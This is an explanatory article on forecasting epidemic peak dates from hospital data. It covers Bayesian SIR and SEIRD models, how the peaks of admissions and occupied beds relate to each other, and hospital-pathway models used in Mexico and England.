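# Forecasting when an epidemic will peak from hospital data, using Bayesian compartmental models

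## Background: epidemic models, hospital data and Bayesian forecasts

During an epidemic, a hospital has to prepare for the day it will need the most beds. Its managers need estimates of the date and the number of beds, and they need to know how wrong either could be. Short-term forecasts can help them adjust their plans and free beds in time, as D'Ambrosio, Kociurzynski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Forecasting local hospital bed demand for COVID-19 using on-request simulations*. In Austin, Texas, a city task force used daily forecasts from a model that Fox, Lachmann and colleagues (2022) describe in *Real-time pandemic surveillance using hospital admissions and mobility data*. The number of COVID-19 patients in intensive care there peaked at 190 on 12 January 2021, close to the estimated capacity of 200. The city had opened an overflow site in a convention centre three days earlier.

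A Bayesian compartmental model is one way to forecast when an epidemic will peak. It divides a population into compartments, such as susceptible or infectious people, and gives the rates at which people move between them. The model is Bayesian because it expresses uncertainty about those rates as probabilities, so its forecast assigns probabilities to the possible peak dates.

### The SIR and SEIRD equations

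The simplest compartmental model in wide use is SIR. It splits N people into S who are susceptible, I who are infectious and R who have recovered and are immune. Huang and Morris (2025), in their review *Infectious Disease Modeling*, write the rate of change of each group as:

dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

The transmission rate β is the average number of contacts a person has per day, multiplied by the chance that a contact between a susceptible and an infectious person transmits the infection. A share I/N of each person's contacts are with infectious people, so each susceptible person has a daily infection risk of βI/N, and the S susceptible people together account for βSI/N new infections a day. This daily number is the incidence of the disease, while I is its prevalence. Infectious people recover at rate γ, so the average infectious period is 1/γ days.

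Grinsztajn, Semenova and colleagues (2020) list the assumptions behind these equations in their tutorial *Bayesian workflow for disease transmission modeling in Stan*. The equations ignore births and unrelated deaths, and assume that immunity lasts and that anyone is equally likely to meet anyone else. Both β and γ stay constant, so people do not change their behaviour as the epidemic grows. The time a person stays infectious follows an exponential distribution, so someone on their tenth day is as likely to recover the next day as someone on their first. This is unrealistic, and modellers of hospital demand often replace this assumption.

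SIR also has no incubation period and no deaths. The SEIRD model adds both: an exposed state E, for people who have caught the infection but cannot yet pass it on, and a state D for the dead. In *On some fundamental challenges in monitoring epidemics*, Vasiliauskaite, Antulov-Fantulin and Helbing (2022) give its equations, which in Greek letters read:

dS/dt = −βSI/N

dE/dt = βSI/N − σE

dI/dt = σE − γI − μI

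dR/dt = γI

dD/dt = μI

People spend an average of 1/σ days in the exposed state. They leave the infectious state by recovering, at rate γ, or by dying, at rate μ, so a fraction μ/(γ + μ) of them die. *Estimation of unreported SARS-CoV-2 cases in Italy using a Susceptible-Exposed-Infectious-Recovered-Dead model* includes a separate state for deaths because death counts depend less than case counts on how a country tests. Models of bed demand add hospital states between infection and recovery or death.

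### Why a wave turns

Two numbers summarise how fast an infection spreads. *The impact of changes in diagnostic testing practices on estimates of COVID-19* (Pitzer, Chitwood and colleagues, 2020) defines the basic reproduction number, R0, as the expected number of people whom one infectious person infects when everyone is susceptible. The effective reproduction number, Rt, is the average number of people each case infects at time t. The R in both stands for reproduction, not the recovered state. In the SIR model, an infectious person passes on β infections a day for 1/γ days, so R0 = β/γ. In SEIRD, R0 is β/(γ + μ) because death also ends the infectious period. The exposed state delays infections without changing their number.

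As the epidemic proceeds, more and more of an infectious person's contacts are with people who are already immune. Only a share S/N can still catch the disease, so with constant transmission Rt = R0 × S/N. Huang and Morris rearrange the second SIR equation to bring this out:

dI/dt = (R0 × S/N − 1) γI

The term in brackets is Rt − 1. While Rt is above 1, each infectious person infects more than one other on average, and I grows. S can only fall, so Rt falls with it, and once S/N drops to 1/R0, I peaks and starts to fall. This happens when half the population has been infected if R0 is 2, or two-thirds if R0 is 3. Transmission continues after the peak, but too slowly to replace the people who stop being infectious, and the epidemic dies out with some people never infected. New infections peak somewhat earlier than I, and occupied hospital beds peak later.

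In a model with constant β, growth can end only when susceptible people run short, but in a real epidemic β can also fall. Dehning, Zierenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring change points in the spread of COVID-19*, fitted an SIR model with a changing transmission rate to German case counts from spring 2020. They estimated that the rate fell from 0.43 per day to 0.25, then 0.15, then 0.09, with the drops close to the dates of three rounds of government restrictions. The recovery rate was about 0.13, so cases began to decline only after the last drop, around 24 March, took transmission below recovery. From the first two weeks of data alone, they had estimated an R0 of 3.4. Had transmission stayed at that level, growth would have continued until about 71% of Germans had caught the virus. A peak date forecast in mid-March from the constant-transmission model would therefore have been badly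 wrong, however well the model fitted the data so far.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior in one school outbreak

Modellers cannot observe β or γ directly, so they infer them from counts. A small influenza outbreak at a British boarding school in January 1978 provides a simple example of how to do this with Bayesian methods. Of the school's 763 boys, 512 fell ill, and the surviving record lists the number in bed on each of 14 days. Grinsztajn and colleagues fit the SIR model to these counts.

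They begin with a prior, a probability distribution for what they believe about the parameters before seeing the counts. For β they choose a bell curve centred on 2 and cut off at zero, which leaves only a small chance of a value above 4. Their prior for γ is also wide and is centred on 0.4 per day. To see what these choices imply, they simulate 1,000 epidemics from the prior alone. In some, almost the whole school is in bed for two weeks, while others start late or die out quickly. A prior should allow roughly this much variation if the estimates are to depend mostly on the data.

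The likelihood is the probability of the observed counts given particular parameter values. For any β and γ, the equations yield a curve I(t). Grinsztajn and colleagues treat this curve as the expected number of boys in bed and model the actual counts as varying around it with a negative binomial distribution, a distribution for counts with an adjustable spread. Parameter values have a high likelihood when their curve is close to the 14 counts.

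Bayes' rule combines the two. Writing θ for the parameters and Y for the data,

p(θ | Y) ∝ p(θ) × p(Y | θ)

or in words, the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. The posterior is the updated distribution: it favours parameter values that were plausible beforehand and also fit the counts. There is rarely a formula for it. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is a family of algorithms that step from one set of parameter values to the next in such a way that, in the long run, they visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Four such chains, with 1,000 retained steps each, gave Grinsztajn and colleagues an R0 of 3.2, with a 95% credible interval (a range that holds 95% of the posterior probability) from 2.7 to 3.9. The average recovery time came out at 1.8 days, with an interval from 1.6 to 2.2.

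To predict hospital counts, a forecaster draws a set of parameter values from the posterior, solves the equations to get a trajectory, and adds random scatter to turn it into counts. Repeating this for many sets produces simulated counts that represent the posterior predictive distribution. Its width reflects both uncertainty about the parameters and the ordinary noise of daily counts. Each trajectory has its own highest day, so the probability of a given peak date is estimated by the share of trajectories that peak on that date.

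In the talk abstract *An Epidemic Enigma*, Li agrees that the SIR curve can fit the school's bed counts very well, but objects that the usual treatments leave out any check of how many boys the fitted model infects in total. For an R0 of 3.2, the standard SIR formula for the final size of an epidemic gives about 95%, or some 727 boys, but only 512 fell ill. Infections without symptoms might explain part of that gap. The recovery time is also odd, since the sick boys spent three to seven days away from class, in bed or convalescing, according to the documentation of pomp's *bsflu*, a copy of the data set in a statistics package. Being in bed is not the same as being infectious, and a model that equates the two can match the curve with parameters that don't measure what their names suggest. Fitting a transmission model to hospital bed counts carries the same risk.

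Grinsztajn and colleagues also had data from all 14 days, including the peak. A planner has data only from the days before the peak, when some estimates may barely differ from their priors. In the German counts for 2–15 March 2020, Dehning and colleagues found that the data clearly informed the transmission rate, but the posteriors for the recovery rate and the reporting delay were almost the same as the priors. A posterior at that stage may be narrow because the modeller chose a narrow prior.

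Karami, Luo and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Comparative study of Bayesian and Frequentist methods for epidemic forecasting*. They fitted the same equations, with the same assumption about errors, by MCMC and by least squares, which picks the single curve closest to the data. The epidemics included simulated ones, the 1918 influenza pandemic, the Bombay plague of 1896–97 and COVID-19. Neither method was better throughout. Least squares did well at the peak in the simulations and after the peak in the real outbreaks, and it often gave the better single-number forecast. The Bayesian fits were more accurate before the peak, particularly with flat priors, and usually represented the uncertainty better. This advantage is modest, and Karami and colleagues limit it to the implementations they tried, but greater accuracy before the peak is useful for forecasting when the peak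 will come.

### Forecasts and projections

A curve of future bed demand can be a forecast or a scenario projection. *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* (Runge, Shea and colleagues, 2024) defines a forecast as an unconditional prediction of what will happen, and a scenario projection as a prediction of what would happen if certain conditions held. Starting from their early estimates for Germany, Dehning and colleagues ran the model forward with the transmission rate unchanged, cut by half, and cut to a tenth from 16 March. Cases kept growing in the first two runs and fell in the third. These runs were projections rather than forecasts because Dehning and colleagues attached no probability to any of the three futures.

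Runge and colleagues concede that forecasts, like projections, rest on assumptions. But a forecaster tries to include the uncertainty about those assumptions in the forecast, so that a single distribution covers all of it. A set of projections can become a forecast if the scenarios span the important uncertainties and someone gives each scenario a probability. By this standard, a peak date from a model with constant transmission is a projection, even if it is called a forecast, unless there is good reason to expect behaviour and policy to stay as they are.

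Usage varies, however. According to the workshop report *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, British government modellers reserve "projection" for an extrapolation that assumes current conditions will persist, and use "scenario" for one that assumes they will change. They also use "nowcast" for a probability distribution for the present state of the epidemic, which is uncertain because the data are incomplete.

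### Why modellers turned to hospital counts in 2020

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the most widely available series was the number of positive tests, which depended heavily on who could get a test. Missing a constant share of infections does little harm because the growth rate stays the same, but a change in testing criteria can change that share. In simulations by Pitzer and colleagues, an abrupt change in criteria temporarily distorted estimates of Rt by up to a factor of two. Testing people without symptoms can also produce more false positives than true ones. Vasiliauskaite and colleagues give the example of a test that wrongly flags 5% of healthy people and is given to 80% of the infectious and 6% of everyone else. In a city of 100,000 with 100 infectious residents, this testing would record 68 true positives and about 300 false ones.

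England's first wave suggests how far this could shift a peak date. Sherratt, Abbott and colleagues (2021) report in *Exploring surveillance data biases when estimating the reproduction number* that daily hospital admissions peaked on 1 April 2020 and deaths on 8 April, but positive tests only on 22 April. They assumed the same delay from infection to a positive test as to admission, so delay alone cannot explain the three-week gap between admissions and positive tests. Expanding testing is the likelier explanation. In the North East and Yorkshire, their estimates of when Rt fell below 1 differed by 21 days depending on whether they used admissions or positive tests.

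Admissions also track the number of occupied beds, which is what planners care about. In Austin, Fox and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between daily admissions and occupied beds six days later. The highest correlation for case counts was 0.72, at eight days. In Mexico, case counts and admissions were nearly the same, because hospitals tested patients with likely symptoms on arrival and there was little testing elsewhere. Capistran, Capella and Christen (2021), in *Forecasting hospital demand in metropolitan areas during the current COVID-19 pandemic*, could therefore treat most confirmed cases as people arriving at hospital.

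Fox and colleagues warn that hospital admissions shift with the age and health of the people catching the virus, and that hospitals under pressure change whom they admit, which is most likely near a peak. *Adherence and sustainability of interventions informing optimal control against the COVID-19 pandemic*, a French study, therefore slightly overstates the reliability of hospital data when it describes them as free of the changes in detection that affect case counts. Some modellers also could not get the data in time. In the United States, federal rules first required hospitals to report COVID-19 admissions in July 2020, and standardised regional figures became available only that December, according to *Missing science*, a review of the country's pandemic data.

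## What "peak date" means for infections, admissions and occupied beds

A peak date is the date when a given series reaches its maximum in one wave. Forecasters have to name the series because infections, admissions and occupied beds can peak from a few days to well over a week apart. A hospital's busiest days may still be ahead when admissions start to fall, because the number of occupied beds can keep rising.

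### New infections peak before prevalence

Prevalence in the SIR model peaks when S falls to N/R0. The condition for incidence, βSI/N, is different. By the product rule, incidence changes at the rate

(β/N) × (I dS/dt + S dI/dt) = (βSI/N) × (βS/N − βI/N − γ)

The last bracket is zero when S − I = N/R0. Berberan-Santos (2020) also derives this condition in *Exact and approximate analytic solutions in the SIR epidemic model*. Since I is positive, S is still above N/R0 at that moment. S can only fall, so the incidence peak always comes before the prevalence peak.

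If R0 is 3 and the epidemic starts with one infectious person for every thousand susceptible, incidence peaks when just over 42% of the population has caught the infection. Prevalence peaks when two-thirds has. Berberan-Santos's approximate formulas put the two peaks about 3.3 and 3.9 average infectious periods after the start. Integrating the equations numerically gives a slightly wider gap of about 0.65 of an infectious period, or about five days if the average infectious period is eight days.

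Tverskoi, Gothard and Rempala (2026) point out in *Approximating Peak Prevalence in Multistage SIR Epidemics* that the rule S = N/R0 depends on infectious periods following an exponential distribution. They study models that split the infectious period into a chain of stages. As the number of stages grows and the average period stays the same, everyone's infectious period approaches the same length, D days. Prevalence is then the number of people infected in the last D days. It rises as long as today's new infections outnumber those of D days ago, and it peaks when the two are equal. If the incidence curve is symmetrical, that happens D/2 days after incidence peaks.

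### Calculating the peak time

The time of the SIR prevalence peak has an exact expression, which Murph, Gibson and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Incidence and Prevalence Peak Data for SIR Forecasting Applications*, trace to a 1956 paper by D. G. Kendall. Let s and i be the susceptible and infectious shares of the population, with starting values s0 and i0, and let τ be the area under the curve of i up to time t. Then dτ/dt = i, and the first SIR equation becomes ds/dτ = −βs, which has the solution s = s0e^(−βτ). The share that has recovered since the start is γτ. Everyone else is infectious, so

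i = s0 + i0 − s0e^(−βτ) − γτ

Since dt = dτ/i, adding up the time until s reaches 1/R0 gives Kendall's integral:

t_peak = ∫ dτ / (s0 + i0 − s0e^(−βτ) − γτ), from τ = 0 to τ = ln(R0 s0)/β

The integral cannot be written in elementary functions, but a computer can evaluate it quickly. *Exact solution of the Kermack and McKendrick SIR differential equations* (2020) gives a version that measures time in average infectious periods, so β and γ appear only as a ratio. If R0 and the starting shares stay the same, doubling the infectious period therefore doubles the time to peak.

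Peak dates also depend on i0, the share of the population infected at the start. Berberan-Santos shows that when i0 is small, changing it shifts the curves in time without altering their shape. Halving it delays every peak by one early doubling time, or ln 2/(R0 − 1) infectious periods. With an R0 of 3 and an eight-day infectious period, the delay is nearly three days.

Murph and colleagues also work in the other direction, from an observed peak to the parameters. Surveillance systems mostly count new cases, so they needed the peak of incidence rather than prevalence. Written in terms of τ, the condition s − i = 1/R0 becomes

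2s0e^(−βτ) + γτ = s0 + i0 + 1/R0

Once the starting shares are fixed, β and γ determine the height and date of the incidence peak, so a known height and date give two equations for the two rates. Murph and colleagues tried four numerical ways of solving these equations on 1,000 simulated epidemics. Evaluating the integral directly and solving the full SIR equations for each candidate pair of rates both reproduced the peak date without error. Two cruder approximations missed the date by an average of 2.2 and 3.2 time steps, which are weeks in their influenza application. The mapping can be used to turn records of past peaks into priors for β and γ.

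Mistaking incidence for prevalence can also change a model's parameter estimates. In an earlier influenza model, the prevalence curve was fitted to weekly estimates of new cases in the United States. Murph and colleagues fitted that model and a corrected version to the 2010–11 season, and obtained different estimates of β, γ and R0. In the uncorrected version, the infectious compartment follows new cases, so β and γ no longer describe infection and recovery.

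The error affected the forecasts less than the parameter estimates. With data up to week 22 the two versions gave similar forecasts, and with data up to week 13 the corrected version had a narrower prediction interval. A single season can't show whether the narrower interval was also more reliable. A model with the wrong series in its infectious compartment may still date the peak in reported cases fairly well, but forecasters should not use the same curve to date the peak of infections. The two series coincide only in special cases, such as a weekly model in which everyone recovers after exactly one week.

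### Occupied beds peak after admissions

Occupancy is related to admissions in much the same way as prevalence is to incidence. The patients in hospital today are the past admissions who have not yet left. If a(t) is the number of admissions per day, L is a patient's length of stay and P(L > u) is the chance of still being in hospital u days after admission, the expected number of occupied beds is

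B(t) = ∫ a(t − u) P(L > u) du, over all u from zero upwards

The same formula gives the number of telephone calls in progress, and much of the theory comes from telephone engineering. Massey (2002) calls the time between peak arrivals and peak load a phase lag in *The Analysis of Queues with Time-Varying Rates for Telecommunication Models*. Eick, Massey and Whitt (1993) had already calculated this lag for a system in which nobody waits, in *The Physics of the Mt/G/∞ Queue*.

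The area under P(L > u) is the mean stay, E[L]. Dividing by it turns P(L > u) into a probability density. If A is a random number of days with that density, then

B(t) = E[L] × E[a(t − A)]

so occupancy is the mean stay times an average of past admissions, taken on average E[A] = E[L²]/(2E[L]) days ago. Near its peak on day T, a broad wave of admissions looks like a parabola, a(t) = M − c(t − T)², where M is the highest daily number. Averaging the parabola gives

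B(t) = E[L] × (M − c(t − T − E[A])² − c Var(A))

The squared term is zero when t = T + E[A], so the number of occupied beds peaks E[L²]/(2E[L]) days after admissions do. The variance term makes this peak somewhat lower than peak admissions times the mean stay.

This lag depends on both the mean length of stay and how much stays vary. The mean is 10 days in all four cases below.

| Lengths of stay | E[L²] | Lag of the bed peak |
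|---|---|---|
| Everyone stays 10 days | 100 | 5 days |
| Erlang distribution with two stages | 150 | 7.5 days |
| Exponential distribution | 200 | 10 days |
| Nine in ten stay 6 days, one in ten stays 46 | 244 | 12.2 days |

A two-stage Erlang stay is the sum of two exponential stays, here with a mean of five days each. It varies less than a single exponential stay with a mean of 10 days. The last row shows the effect of a few very long stays, which make up a tenth of admissions but nearly half of all bed-days, and keep occupancy rising after admissions have started to fall. Massey warns that long-tailed distributions can have a reasonable mean and still produce enormous lags.

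For a broad wave, the six-day lag in Austin would fit a mean stay of six days if stays were exponentially distributed, or twelve days if every stay were the same length. A modeller therefore needs the distribution of stays, not only their average, to work out the lag.

The formula also overstates the lag when the wave is narrow compared with the stays. In *Flattening the Curve*, Palomo, Pender and colleagues (2020) calculated the lag for admissions that follow a bell curve. If stays are exponentially distributed with a mean of 10 days, occupied beds peak 2.9 days after admissions when the curve has a standard deviation of two days, and 4.5 days after when it has one of four. The lag approaches 10 days as the wave widens, so measures that flatten a wave can also lengthen the lag. For a standard deviation of 15 days, about what they fitted to confirmed US cases in spring 2020, their formula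 gives a lag of eight days. If all stays are the same length, the lag is half that length, however wide the curve is.

Intensive care has its own peak date. Baas, Dijkstra and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time forecasting of COVID-19 bed occupancy in wards and Intensive Care Units*, model a Dutch hospital's ward and intensive care separately and count transfers from the ward among the arrivals in intensive care. Because transferred patients have already spent some days on the ward, arrivals in intensive care tend to peak later than hospital admissions. The lag to the peak in occupied intensive-care beds is counted from the peak in those arrivals.

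### Deciding when a peak occurred

These derivations assume each series is a smooth curve with one maximum. Recorded counts are noisier, so two people looking at the same wave may disagree about when it peaked.

Random variation alone can put the highest daily count on a different day from the peak of the underlying curve. In a wave that peaks at an expected 100 admissions a day and has a standard deviation of 15 days, the expected number five days before or after the peak is still about 95. If daily counts follow a Poisson distribution, their standard deviation near the peak is about 10, twice that drop of 5. The highest count can therefore easily fall most of a week from the underlying peak. If hospitals also record fewer admissions at weekends, the highest count will nearly always fall on a weekday.

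A seven-day average removes the weekly cycle and much of the noise, but forecasters have to say which days it covers. An average over the seven days ending today peaks about three days later than one centred on today. Forecasters can also predict the peak week instead of the day. For the influenza challenge described in its *Forecast Targets*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) asked for the peak week of the 2015–16 season and, as a separate target, the peak intensity. The rule for the start of the season required three consecutive weeks at or above a baseline, so one unusually high week did not count as the start.

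Smoothing does little to identify a single peak date when occupancy plateaus. In the wave just described, the expected count stays within 5% of its maximum for almost ten days, and in a broader wave it does so for longer. Occupancy can also level off because the hospital is full. The formula for B(t) describes demand because it assumes every patient gets a bed immediately, whereas the recorded count stops at capacity. For a plateau, a range of dates, such as all days within 5% of the maximum, is more useful to planners than a single day. If a forecast still has to give one day, it needs a rule for ties, such as choosing the earliest.

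A wave with two peaks of nearly equal height is harder to handle. If admissions reach 200 on 10 January and 198 on 7 February, adding three late-reported admissions to the February figure moves the peak date by four weeks. A forecast should put probability on both dates. Averaging them would give a date in late January, when the hospital may have been relatively quiet.

If the second maximum is part of a new wave, there may be two correct peak dates. In the 2025–26 influenza season in the United States, a wave of type A peaked in late December and a wave of type B in March, according to a CDC presentation summarised by the immunisation network IZ Summit Partners (2026). On 27 February, *Respiratory Outlook 2025/26* (2026), from the forecasting platform Metaculus, described the seasonal influenza peak as over. That could be right for all influenza admissions, if they never exceeded December's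 maximum, but it was too early for type B.

Forecasters can deal with this by defining when a wave ends, perhaps once the smoothed series has fallen to half its maximum, though any such threshold is a convention. They can also avoid the problem by asking when the highest value in a fixed season will occur. Metaculus' *When will the maximum weekly rate of new hospital admissions per 100,000* (2025) does this for influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus. The question opened in June 2025 and was set to resolve on 27 June 2026, well after the winter.

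A late resolution date also leaves time for corrections. For the most recent week in CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026), fewer than 80% of hospitals had reported in 26 states and in the country as a whole. Missing reports can make admissions appear to have peaked when they are still rising. If admissions rise by 10% in a week but the first count includes only 80% of them, the published figure will be 12% below the previous week's. The forecaster therefore has to say which version of the data will determine the peak date.

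If a trajectory is still rising on the last day of a 28-day forecast, its highest value is on day 28, but day 28 is not its peak date. The forecaster should count that trajectory as peaking after the window, or not at all. If the series falls from the first day, the peak has already happened. The highest occupancy within the window doesn't show when the wave will peak, but it is still useful for planning because it indicates how many beds the hospital may need in that period. Baas and colleagues forecast it directly, a few days ahead, so that a hospital can judge the risk of running out of beds.

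The peak date also depends on the area covered. If two cities of equal size have identical bell-shaped waves, each with a standard deviation of 15 days, that peak four weeks apart, their combined admissions have a single peak. It falls two weeks after the first city's peak and two weeks before the second's, so neither city could use it for planning.

Before making a forecast, the forecaster has to specify the series, place, smoothing, time window, data version and a rule for ties. For example, the target might be the earliest day between 1 November and 31 March on which the centred seven-day average of COVID-19 patients in intensive care in Austin reaches its maximum, according to the data published on 30 June. If the average is still rising on 31 March, the answer is "after the window".

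## How SEIRD models follow patients through hospital

Forecasting a peak in occupied beds from a model of infections requires knowing what share of infected people will go to hospital, when they will arrive and how long they will stay. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Mexico's public health authorities used a SEIRD model with hospital compartments for more than 70 metropolitan areas and all 32 states.

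### Mexico's model, from infection to discharge or death

Capistrán, Capella and Christen (2020), in *Forecasting hospital demand during COVID-19 pandemic outbreaks*, give the equations in full. After the incubation period, a fraction f of infected people become ill enough to go to a hospital (IS). The rest have mild symptoms or none (IA). Both groups infect others:

dS/dt = −λS

dE/dt = λS − σ1 E

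dIA/dt = (1 − f) σ1 E − γ1 IA

dIS/dt = f σ1 E − σ2 IS

λ = (βA IA + βS IS)/Neff

Here λ is each susceptible person's daily risk of infection, and Neff, the effective population size, is the number of people the wave can reach.

People in IS go to a hospital after an average of 1/σ2 days. A fraction g of them need a bed, and the others recover at home. Those who need a bed first spend a short time on a ward (H1). A fraction h of them then move to intensive care or respiratory support (U1), while the others stay on the ward until they recover (H2). Patients in U1 eventually reach a critical stage of about a day (U2), after which a fraction i die and the rest return to a ward to recover (H3):

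dH1/dt = g σ2 IS − σ3 H1

dH2/dt = (1 − h) σ3 H1 − γ3 H2

dU1/dt = h σ3 H1 − σ4 U1

dU2/dt = σ4 U1 − μ U2

dH3/dt = (1 − i) μ U2 − γ4 H3

dD/dt = i μ U2

In these equations μ is the rate of leaving the critical stage, not the death rate of the basic SEIRD model. Capistrán and colleagues set g to 4.4%, h to 25% and i to 50%, using published estimates and records from the Mexican Social Security Institute. They also fixed the average stays:

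| State | Who is in it | Mean stay | Sub-compartments |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | Infected, not yet infectious | 5 days | 4 |
| IA | Mild or no symptoms | 7 days | 3 |
| IS | Severe symptoms, not yet in hospital | 4 days | 3 |
| H1 | First days in hospital | 2 days | 10 |
| H2 | Ward patients who will recover | 10 days | 3 |
| U1 | Intensive care or respiratory support | 10 days | 3 |
| U2 | Critical stage | 1 day | 1 |
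| H3 | Back on a ward after intensive care | 4 days | 5 |

Daily admissions are the flow into H1, g σ2 IS, summed over the day. In the version published in 2021, Capistran and colleagues take H1 + H2 as the number of occupied ward beds and U1 as the number in intensive care. These totals leave out patients in U2 and H3, who are still in hospital and, with the values above, account for about 6% of all bed-days.

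λ does not include any of the hospital states, so hospital patients infect nobody in this model. With the transmission parameters fixed, changing the lengths of stay therefore moves the peak in occupied beds but not the peak in infections.

### Exponential stays and Erlang stays

Each outflow in these equations is a constant rate times the number of people in the compartment, such as γ3 H2. If no new patients arrived, H2 would shrink in proportion to e^(−γ3 t), so lengths of stay follow an exponential distribution, like the infectious period in SIR. With a mean of 10 days, nearly 10% of patients would leave within a day of arriving, and 5% would stay more than 30 days.

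To make stays less variable, modellers split a compartment X into m sub-compartments. Patients pass through them in order, leaving each one at m times the original rate r:

dX1/dt = inflow − m r X1

dXk/dt = m r X(k−1) − m r Xk, for k = 2 to m

The whole stay then has an Erlang distribution with m stages. Its mean is still 1/r, but its standard deviation falls from 1/r to 1/(r√m). Modellers call this method the linear chain trick. With three sub-compartments, as in H2, only 0.4% of patients leave within a day and 0.6% stay for more than 30 days. The sub-compartments have no medical meaning and are used only to give the stays a realistic distribution.

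The choice of m affects the peak date. Under the lag formula for a broad wave, U1 peaks 6.7 days after arrivals there peak, compared with 10 days if stays are exponentially distributed with the same mean.

Splitting the infectious compartments into chains of sub-compartments also changes the height and timing of the epidemic's peak. In an example from *A model with exposure in the epidemiological sense. Part 1* (2026), going from one sub-compartment to 20 raised peak prevalence by 227% and brought the peak 62% earlier, although R0 rose by only 2.5%. The effect on a fitted model should be smaller, at least early in a wave, because fitting adjusts the transmission rate to match the growth in the data. *Revisiting the Linear Chain Trick in epidemiological models* (Plötzke, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) also finds that models with exponentially distributed stays can mispredict both the size and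 the timing of peaks.

### EpiBeds: separating patients by outcome

In England, patient records showed that length of stay depended heavily on the patient's eventual outcome. Everyone in a compartment has the same distribution of stays, so *EpiBeds* (Overton, Pellis and colleagues, 2022) gives each outcome its own compartment. On admission, patients enter HR if they will recover without intensive care, HC if they will go to intensive care, or HD if they will die on the ward. Intensive care has two compartments, CM for patients who will survive it and CD for those who will die there. Survivors then return to a ward, in MR.

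If A is the number of admissions per day, pC the share of patients who will enter intensive care and pD the share of those who will die there, the intensive-care branch is:

dHC/dt = pC A − rHC HC

dCM/dt = (1 − pD) rHC HC − rCM CM

dCD/dt = pD rHC HC − rCD CD

Occupied intensive-care beds are CM + CD, and total occupancy is the sum of all six hospital compartments.

The usual alternative is one ward compartment with several exits, each with its own rate. In an earlier version of *EpiBeds*, Overton, Pellis and colleagues (2021) point out that this is equivalent to a single exit rate followed by a random choice of destination, so patients wait equally long on average whichever exit they take. In England's first wave, patients who went to intensive care spent an average of 2.8 days on the ward first, while those who recovered on the ward stayed for 9.4 days and those who died there for 8.9.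 The average over all three groups is 8.4 days. In a broad wave, a single compartment with that mean would put the peak in intensive-care arrivals more than five days too late.

The Mexican model avoids most of this error because its patients spend only two days in H1 before their paths divide. But it assumes that survivors and non-survivors stay equally long in intensive care. In England's first wave, survivors spent an average of 15.9 days there and those who died 11.8. In the second wave, the averages were 8.6 and 15.3 days. Overton and colleagues suggest that better treatment and a younger mix of patients may explain the reversal.

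EpiBeds divides the incubation period into three stages and the delay from symptoms to admission into two. It uses a single compartment for each stay within the hospital, because the standard deviation of the length of stay was close to the mean, as in an exponential distribution. The English data suggest that the Mexican model's chains of three to ten sub-compartments make hospital stays too uniform in length.

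### What 10,000 infections mean for a hospital

In EpiBeds, Overton and colleagues assume that 55% of infections cause no symptoms and that 8% of people with symptoms need hospital care. Of 10,000 infected people, 4,500 would therefore have symptoms, and 360 of those would go to hospital.

For the first wave, they estimate that 12.5% of admitted patients entered intensive care and 31.7% died without entering it, and that 34.4% of those in intensive care died. The second-wave estimates are 12.7%, 23.4% and 29.6%. Multiplying the number of patients in each stage by the mean stay gives the bed-days:

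| Stage | Patients, wave 1 | Mean stay | Bed-days | Patients, wave 2 | Mean stay | Bed-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward, then discharge | 201 | 9.4 | 1,882 | 230 | 10.0 | 2,305 |
| Ward, then death | 114 | 8.9 | 1,019 | 84 | 12.2 | 1,024 |
| Ward, before intensive care | 45 | 2.8 | 126 | 46 | 2.7 | 123 |
| Intensive care, then ward | 30 | 15.9 | 470 | 32 | 8.6 | 276 |
| Intensive care, then death | 15 | 11.8 | 183 | 14 | 15.3 | 207 |
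| Ward, after intensive care | 30 | 11.9 | 350 | 32 | 6.5 | 208 |

The first-wave total is about 4,030 bed-days, including about 650 in intensive care. If the 10,000 people caught the virus at a steady rate over 100 days, they would fill about 40 beds on an average day, six or seven of them in intensive care. The second-wave values give a slightly higher total of 4,140 bed-days, but only about 480 of these are in intensive care. A planner who kept using the first-wave values in the second wave would overestimate the demand for intensive care by about 35%, even with a perfect forecast of admissions.

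The first step, from infections to admissions, is the least certain. Overton and colleagues took the 55% and the 8% from earlier studies, which estimated that anywhere from 3.6% to 15.5% of people with symptoms need hospital care. At those extremes, the same 10,000 infections would lead to 162 or about 700 admissions.

With the Mexican values, f at 5% and g at 4.4%, only 22 of the 10,000 would go to hospital. But Capistran and colleagues assumed the 5% when they set Neff to the whole population. They show that hospital demand in their model depends only on the product Neff × f × g, so a larger f with a smaller Neff can give the same demand. After the first peak they set f to 40%, which would mean 175 admissions per 10,000 infections. The model can therefore be useful for forecasting beds while providing little information about how many people have caught the virus.

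### How the wrong pathway spoils a fit to occupied beds

Foutel-Rodier, Blanquart and colleagues (2020), in *From individual-based epidemic models to McKendrick-von Foerster PDEs*, fitted two hospital models to French data from March to May 2020. Instead of writing an equation for each compartment, they track n(t, a), the number of people on day t who caught the virus a days earlier. If p(a, i) is the chance of being in state i by then, the number of people in that state is

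ni(t) = ∫ n(t, a) p(a, i) da

This gives the same results as the SIR equations if the chance of still being infectious is e^(−γa), but it also allows lengths of stay that are not exponentially distributed.

In the first model by Foutel-Rodier and colleagues, the admission model, severe cases enter hospital, some of them move to intensive care, and only patients in intensive care can die. This simple pathway closely matched daily counts of hospital admissions, intensive-care admissions and deaths. These counts depend on when people enter each state, not on how long they stay there. The fit was poor when they used the same pathway for occupied beds and discharges.

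They found two likely causes. The first was the assumption that every death happens in intensive care. Earlier French estimates were that 19% of hospital patients entered intensive care and 18.1% died, so under this assumption 95% of intensive care patients would have to die. French surveillance data put the figure at 23%. In the English cohort above, 114 of about 130 deaths occurred on ordinary wards. The second likely cause was that occupancy had risen quickly and fallen slowly, which a single-peaked distribution of lengths of stay could not easily reproduce.

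The second model, the occupancy model, lets some critically ill patients die soon after admission. It also assumes that 70% of the less severe patients stay for an average of 7.4 days and the other 30% for an average of 47.5 days. This model matched all six series well. Its estimates of transmission were close to those of the admission model. The reproduction number during lockdown was 0.734 instead of 0.745, and the number of infections before 17 March was 952,000 instead of 985,000. The admission model was therefore adequate for estimating transmission, but not for predicting bed occupancy.

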